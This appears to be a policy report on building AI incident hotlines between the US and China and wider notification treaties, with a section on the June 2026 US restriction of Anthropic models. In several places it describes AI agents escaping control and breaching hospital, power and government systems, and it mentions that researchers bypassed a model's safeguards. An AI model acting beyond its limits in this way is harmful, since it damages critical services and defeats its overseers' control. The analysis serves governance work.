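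Civilian agencies would run the line. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. The Chinese side could pair the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and examines models before release. Each pair would combine diplomats who know how to run such a line with people who understand the messages sent over it. The Cyberspace Administration could also lead the Chinese side, which would put American callers in direct touch with technical staff.

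The Chinese scholar Liu Chong has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response. This would fill a gap in the Elmgren and Koh design, under which two officials could agree that a "serious" incident needs a call but disagree about whether 40 infected computers are serious. Numbered levels, each with an agreed action, would reduce such disputes. Chinese officials already know the method because China's emergency plan sorts domestic emergencies into four levels. But negotiating definitions could take a long time and may be hard, since the two governments have not agreed on what to call the technology. They could exchange names and telephone numbers first and add the levels later.

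Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposes a broader hotline that would cover military as well as civilian AI. The countries could also agree to announce large training runs and the deployment of new AI-enabled weapons. These notices would prevent some surprises, but a competitor would also learn from them when a new model was coming, which makes them much harder to accept than a call about an accident. Elmgren and Koh's narrower version gives up the benefits of Ruhl's for a better chance that both governments will agree to it and keep using it.

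### How earlier hotlines performed

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. The Soviet ambassador in Washington had relied on a messenger to take his telegrams to the telegraph office, and he later recalled praying that the man wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. Leaders used the hotline during the Six Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1971 the two countries agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons.

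The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987, handle more routine messages, such as notices of missile launches. Staff who exchange notices on ordinary days know how the equipment works and what a normal message looks like. Elmgren and Koh borrow this idea of routine exchange and suggest that an American AI centre could also copy the staffing, with a director from the State Department and a technical deputy.

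China and the United States have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defence telephone line since 2008. Their record is poor.

| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The US bombs China's embassy in Belgrade | China did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline |
| 2001 | American and Chinese military aircraft collide near Hainan | China did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline |
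| 2020 | Chinese commanders fear an American attack | The top US general reportedly reassured his counterpart on the defence line |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | China left the defence line dormant and cancelled related military talks |
| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crosses the United States | China left the defence line dormant |

Of these cases, the embassy bombing is the most like an AI accident. The United States said it had hit the building by mistake and wanted to explain, as it would if one of its companies' AI agents damaged Chinese hospitals. Chinese leaders were angry and didn't answer the phone. An incident channel could fail in the same way when an explanation would be most useful.

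The call in 2020 got through, and the Chinese side had a reason to listen because it wanted to know what the Americans intended. US officials had learned that China's armed forces feared a surprise attack before the American election, and General Mark Milley allegedly promised his counterpart that he would call ahead if an attack was coming. In the other four cases, China showed its displeasure by refusing to talk. If a runaway American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital group, Beijing would have a strong practical reason to answer, since it would need to know how to stop the agent. It might still refuse at first out of anger.

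Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because military contacts are especially likely to be disrupted when relations worsen. The events of 2022 support this view, but earlier cases are less clear. The calls that China ignored in 1999 and 2001 were on the leaders' hotline, while the successful call of 2020 was between generals. Weekly contact between civilian staff may be harder to cut off than the leaders' hotline or calls between generals, but nobody has tried it with China in an AI emergency.

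The public record may also be misleading. Ruhl points out that most crisis communication is classified and that we can't know what would have happened without the hotlines. Because refusals to answer make news and calls that settle a misunderstanding may stay secret for decades, the hotlines have probably worked somewhat better than the known cases suggest. That does little to help an official decide how far to rely on one.

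### What a call can change

The main benefit would be fewer accidents mistaken for attacks. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in their power companies' computers and put the chance of an accident at 70 percent and of a deliberate attack at 30 percent. Suppose also that the United States would call after 80 percent of accidents, and would make a false call, claiming an accident, after 20 percent of attacks. If it calls, the chance that this was an accident rises to

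(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 90 percent.

If the government doesn't call, the chance of an accident falls to about 37 percent, because an honest government would probably have called if there had been one. The next table compares this with a country whose companies report badly, so its government learns of only 30 percent of accidents in time to call.

| | Chance of an accident after a call | Chance of an accident after silence |
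|---|---|---|
| Good domestic reporting | 90% | 37% |
| Poor domestic reporting | 78% | 67% |

A channel can therefore make matters worse if a country's domestic reporting is poorer than its rival believes. If Chinese officials wrongly assumed that Washington heard about every incident, they would treat its silence as a sign of attack and put the chance of an accident at 37 percent, when the correct figure was 67 percent. This is another reason for both countries to build domestic reporting early and to be honest with each other about how much their companies are required to report.

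US officials could realistically mistake a Chinese AI accident for an attack. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, although the known accidental breaches of 2026 all involved American developers. An official who shares his view might assume that a runaway Chinese agent was attacking on orders. A prompt and detailed call from Beijing could change that official's mind.

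The second benefit is speed, and its value depends on how quickly the harm spreads. In the earlier timetable, the two warnings involving a fast company arrive after 86 hours and 39 hours. If an agent starts on one computer and the number it controls doubles every 12 hours, it controls about 144 computers after 86 hours and about 10 after 39. If the number doubles every hour, both warnings come far too late and the hospitals have to rely on their own defences.

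The two countries could also learn from each other when there is no emergency. VOA's experts thought a first meeting would be worthwhile even if the two sides only described recent incidents, their safety practices and their views of the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called this conversation "the low-hanging fruit". It might also reduce a disagreement that made the Geneva talks fail, in which one side thought loss of control was urgent and the other thought it was theoretical.

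### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to the channel is China's history of silence. Ruhl treats that history as a further reason to build the habit of talking, and regular use between technical staff might help. If its calls go unanswered, a country that has kept up its own monitoring and emergency plans is roughly where it would have been without the channel, but one that cut them because it expected a warning is much worse off.

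A government could also lie, describing a real attack as an accident to delay retaliation or inventing a threat to make its rival disconnect important systems. The receiving side can protect itself by asking for details it can check, such as the addresses the agent is using, or by asking the sender to stop the agent at a stated time. In the earlier example, if such checks reduce the share of attacks that come with a false call from 20 percent to 5 percent, a call raises the probability that the incident is an accident to 97 percent. An attacker could still supply true details and pause the agent on request, so the victim should keep defending its networks during the conversation.

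Honest reports carry a different danger because they reveal weaknesses. A Chinese or American intelligence service could learn how to get into a hospital's systems from a message describing how an agent did it. Chan suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well both sides protect what they receive. The sender can usually give a useful warning by identifying the agent's traffic and the software to disconnect, while withholding how to exploit the flaw until the software's makers have fixed it.

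Trump's reluctance to open up American AI reflects a worry that safety talks will help China catch up. An incident message doesn't need to include a model's weights or training methods, so the channel gives away little. Sharing research is riskier because a test for biological dangers, for example, may show a rival how to extract dangerous knowledge from its own model.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines that risk subject by subject, considering whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It identifies two suitable subjects: shared protocols and ways of verifying what the other side is doing with AI. An agreed incident form and a procedure for confirming that an agent has stopped are both shared protocols. The two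 governments could therefore begin with the subjects that the channel needs most and leave tests for dangerous capabilities until they trust each other more.

Finally, China may demand something in return for taking part, as it has done with earlier bilateral arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to take the danger about equally seriously, since neither would then gain by withholding cooperation to win concessions. They find some signs of this in Xi's mention of a technological "loss of control" and in the worry Mythos caused among Chinese as well as American specialists. But Chinese policymakers still seem to think a real loss of control is a long way off.

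Much Chinese suspicion of American motives remains. Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, Asia Times reported. Even so, November was mildly encouraging. On 16 November the United States tightened its limits on China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later Xi still called for the two countries to work together on AI safety, whereas in Geneva a similar dispute over export controls had taken over the talks.

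## Multilateral arrangements and countries without frontier developers

If the United States and China start warning each other about AI incidents, neither will have to tell Brazil, Kenya or Germany. Most countries have no frontier developer. On their own, they can repair their hospitals' networks and set conditions for companies that sell AI in their markets, but they can't inspect or stop a training run in California or Hangzhou. They may also rely on foreign models to find flaws in their own software, in which case another government can interrupt that work.

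### The American restriction of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter restricting both versions.

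The order covered fewer people than the shutdown that followed, so accounts differ on who lost access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government told the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US citizens and lawful permanent residents could legally have kept their access. But Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

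The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) counts the 18 days until the controls were lifted, but the public went without Fable for about 19.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. He cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation aimed at military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites an export control expert as saying that the Commerce Department had never before used its power to impose interim controls under the 2018 law.

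Lawyers doubted that either power applied, because people who query a model receive answers but not its weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have that power.

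The government could reply that access makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code.

These doubts did little to help foreign users. Anthropic obeyed the order at once because the letter threatened criminal penalties. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order, and the controls ended a week later. A foreign hospital that depends on an American model should therefore expect to lose access on the day of such an order, even if a court would eventually overturn the order.

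The order may also have done little for American security. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, Chinese intelligence officers could have used a Chinese model to find them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this claim, but the government's letter gave no details that would contradict it.

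Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether unrestricted models had the same capability, what evidence he had, and who could restore access (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

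### What allies lost

Key (2026) thought the immediate disruption was small because Fable had been available for only a few days (*What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). Losing Mythos mattered more for defence. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that Project Glasswing had given organisations in more than 15 countries access to it. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that around 50 organisations had access to Mythos 5. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so organisations with the earlier Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it.

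On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also exempted the partners' foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations that regained access as American. An Indian engineer at an American power company could therefore regain access before a British engineer at a British one. When the government withdrew the controls four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. The withdrawal, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, was based on an assessment of the risks "now presented" by the models, so a different assessment could bring the controls back.

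*Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the British government asked for an exemption, Washington said there was "zero chance", even though Britain is an ally and its AI Security Institute had worked with Anthropic to test Fable's safeguards before its release.

In the earlier patching example, a hospital with six months of repairs to make is exposed for two months. If a cut-off stopped its work completely for 18 days, the exposure would rise to about 2.6 months. A six-month cut-off would raise it to eight months, or to five if the hospital could continue at half speed with a weaker model. These figures are upper limits, because much of the repair time is spent testing and installing patches, which doesn't require the newest AI.

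A country without a frontier developer can prepare for losing access to foreign models by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. The US and Chinese governments can't then take that model away, although either might prevent the release of its successor. Officials would still need to check the model for hidden faults and retain staff who know how to use it.

The dependence extends to safety testing. Anthropic did not give the British institute its next model, Mythos 5.1, before the release on 1 September, and ITPro could not establish why (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). LBC's *White House reinstates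 UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also attributes the Mythos 5.1 decision to the White House, and reports that the White House restored access after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

Narayan confirmed in October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

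European researchers disagree about how to reduce this dependence. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to build its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Company valuations support Röttger's pessimism. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reports that Mistral, France's leading AI company, was in talks to raise money at about one-fortieth of Anthropic's valuation.

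Contracts with companies would not have been enough in June, however, because Anthropic had to obey its own government whatever it had promised its customers. Europe would need a commitment from Washington and a way to deter Washington from breaking it. The Netherlands has one possible source of leverage in ASML, whose machines every maker of the most advanced chips needs. Using that leverage would risk a trade conflict with an ally that Europe also depends on for defence.

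### What existing arrangements do about incidents

A country that can't prevent AI accidents abroad at least wants prompt warning of them. Several international arrangements deal with AI safety, but none requires a government to warn every country at risk.

The EU comes closest to a working alarm system. Under its AI Act, the serious incidents that developers must report to the AI Office include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it:

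- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm.

The period begins only when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

Neither the Act nor the code requires the AI Office to warn governments outside the EU. OpenAI knew about the Australian Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach had counted as serious under the code, OpenAI would have had to report it to the AI Office by 17 August, but the code would not have required the office to pass the report on to the Australian government.

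The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has worked on a common form for describing AI incidents. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 items, such as the type of harm and the system involved. Seven are mandatory, so a report without them is incomplete, but nobody has to submit a report. The OECD also runs a public monitor that collects incidents from news stories. The monitor is useful for studying trends, but it can't include a breach that the company has kept quiet.

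National AI institutes work together in a network launched in 2024 by Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a 2025 exercise, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and dangerous cyber abilities, partly to find out whether different laboratories get the same results. The institutes' staff know each other and would be sensible people to call in an emergency, but the institutes have no duty to call each other. China was not a founding member, and the British institute's experience in September shows that a member's access to models can depend on another member's government.

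The United Nations has the widest membership but does the least about individual incidents. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts to summarise research on AI's risks and benefits each year, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only civilian AI. The panel could tell a government without its own experts that agents have become harder to contain, but it would not alert that government's health ministry when an agent escaped.

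| Arrangement | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Are other states told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most capable models | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days for companies that sign the code | No duty to tell states outside the EU |
| OECD framework | Anyone who chooses to use it | No fixed recipient | No deadline | Only if someone shares the report |
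| Network of AI institutes | Institutes that take part in a test | The other members | After each exercise | Members share test results, with no duty to report incidents |
| UN panel and dialogue | Appointed scientists, and governments in discussion | All UN members | Once a year | Yes, but they receive general findings and no alerts |

### Lessons from nuclear accidents and epidemics

Two older treaties do require governments to warn each other. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told nobody abroad. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed unexpected radiation on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. By the end of September, states had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

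The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and could affect the safety of another country. The government must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply information that helps others protect themselves, such as the weather that will carry the radioactive material. Each country names a contact who is always available. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

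The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has a mixed record. Japan told the IAEA about the emergency at Fukushima on the day it began in March 2011, although the agency's director soon complained that he needed more timely detail. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium, and no government admitted releasing it. A 2019 study by Olivier Masson and colleagues traced it to the southern Urals and identified Russia's Mayak nuclear complex as the likely source. Russia denied responsibility. The concentrations in most of Europe were harmless, so Russia might also have argued that it had no duty to report. Disputes over whether an incident is serious enough to report would be common with AI, because most known breaches so far have done little damage.

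The International Health Regulations are more precise. Countries rewrote them in 2005, after China had concealed the early cases of SARS, and 196 states and territories became parties. A government must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and it must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of completing the assessment. The two periods allow up to 72 hours. Some diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. For most others, officials answer four questions:

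1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country must report if at least two of the answers are yes. The WHO can then inform other countries in confidence. It can also ask a government to respond within 24 hours to unofficial information, such as a news story. If the government won't cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

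China missed the 24-hour limit at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019 and asked China about it on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had worked out most or all of the virus's genetic sequence several days before it became public on 11 January. The WHO could ask for information under the regulations but could not compel a prompt or complete answer.

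Reporting honestly can also hurt a country. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations require countries to justify measures that go beyond the WHO's advice, but that did not prevent the bans. A government that reports an escaped AI agent might similarly expect other countries to block its companies' products. An AI treaty would need stronger protection, such as a promise not to ban a product solely because its maker reported an accident and is cooperating.

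The four health questions could be adapted to AI with little change. A break-in by an agent at a foreign government's website would be unusual and would already have crossed a border, so it would require a report even if it did no serious harm. This threshold is lower than the one Elmgren and Koh propose for the US–China channel, and the Medicare breach would have met it. The 72-hour allowance would be harder to adapt, because an agent can spread through computer networks much faster than that. An AI treaty could require a short first alert within hours and a proper assessment later.

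Detection will be harder to reproduce for AI. Sweden discovered the Chernobyl accident without Soviet disclosure, and European stations found the ruthenium without Russia's help. Investigators can trace radiation by its chemistry and the wind, and a new disease by its genes. An intrusion by an AI agent may leave no such trace outside the developer's records. Like the US–China channel, a notification treaty for AI would therefore depend on domestic reporting laws and would have to require each member to pass one.

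### Many parties or two

An arrangement between the United States and China covers the countries with the leading developers but leaves out most of the possible victims. Linking every pair of the UN's 193 members directly would take 18,528 lines (193 × 192 / 2). If only the United States and China could cause a serious AI accident, 383 lines would be enough (one between them and 382 linking them to the other 191 members). If a central office received and passed on warnings, as the IAEA and the WHO do, each country would need only one line, for a total of 193.

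Wider membership makes secrets harder to keep. Suppose a warning describes an unrepaired software flaw, and each government that receives it has a 1 percent chance of leaking it. With 192 recipients acting independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁹², or about 85 percent. A central office could reduce this danger by telling most countries only which software to disconnect, and giving the technical details only to the software's makers and the countries under attack. The nuclear convention already distinguishes countries at risk from the rest.

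Two governments can also agree on definitions and change their procedures after a test call more easily than a larger group can. But their agreement gives other countries no say in which incidents count as serious, and a Kenyan official has little reason to trust the United States or China to pass on a warning that would embarrass its own government. Multilateral negotiation can be quick. States completed the Chernobyl convention in five months, while memories of the accident were fresh. But rewriting the International Health Regulations after SARS took about two years, and the new version did not enter into force until 2007.

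The two leading AI powers disagree about how many countries should take part. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the UN's scientific panel, and the United States was one of the two countries opposed. The Trump administration worries that global regulation would hold back American companies, and it also has an interest in keeping decisions about American models in Washington. As long as it can grant or withhold access country by country, allies have an incentive to stay on good terms with it, and a common rule would weaken that incentive.

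The administration has been more open to smaller groups of allies. At the G7 summit in June, leaders of wealthy democracies discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, but the meeting produced nothing binding. Such a group could share warnings quickly among governments that already exchange intelligence. It would exclude China and many of the countries least able to defend themselves.

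China supports a larger role for the UN and in 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. This also serves its interests, because many developing countries want access to AI and resent being left out of rich countries' decisions. China can therefore expect more support in the UN than in a group led by the United States. A forum where most members want cheaper technology is also a good place to criticise American chip controls. China's support for wider governance doesn't show that it would report its own accidents promptly, and its record on epidemics is a reason to ask for firm reporting duties before giving it credit for the proposal.

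Britain is trying to position itself between them. LBC reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" for one set of global principles on frontier AI, and plans to make this the main focus of its G20 presidency. Trump's opposition makes binding limits unlikely. A notification agreement is more likely, because it wouldn't restrict what countries build and the Trump administration has already accepted the idea of incident warnings in its talks with China.

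Countries without frontier developers also don't have to wait for either power. A group of them could jointly require every frontier company that sells in their markets to warn any member whose systems its AI has entered, even if the model was not on sale. They could set up a shared office, staffed day and night, to receive the warnings. A company might withdraw a product from one small country that made this demand, but it would find it much harder to abandon the combined markets of the EU, Britain, Japan and Australia. The rule would not apply to a developer that does no business in any of these markets, and the US government might treat it as a trade barrier.
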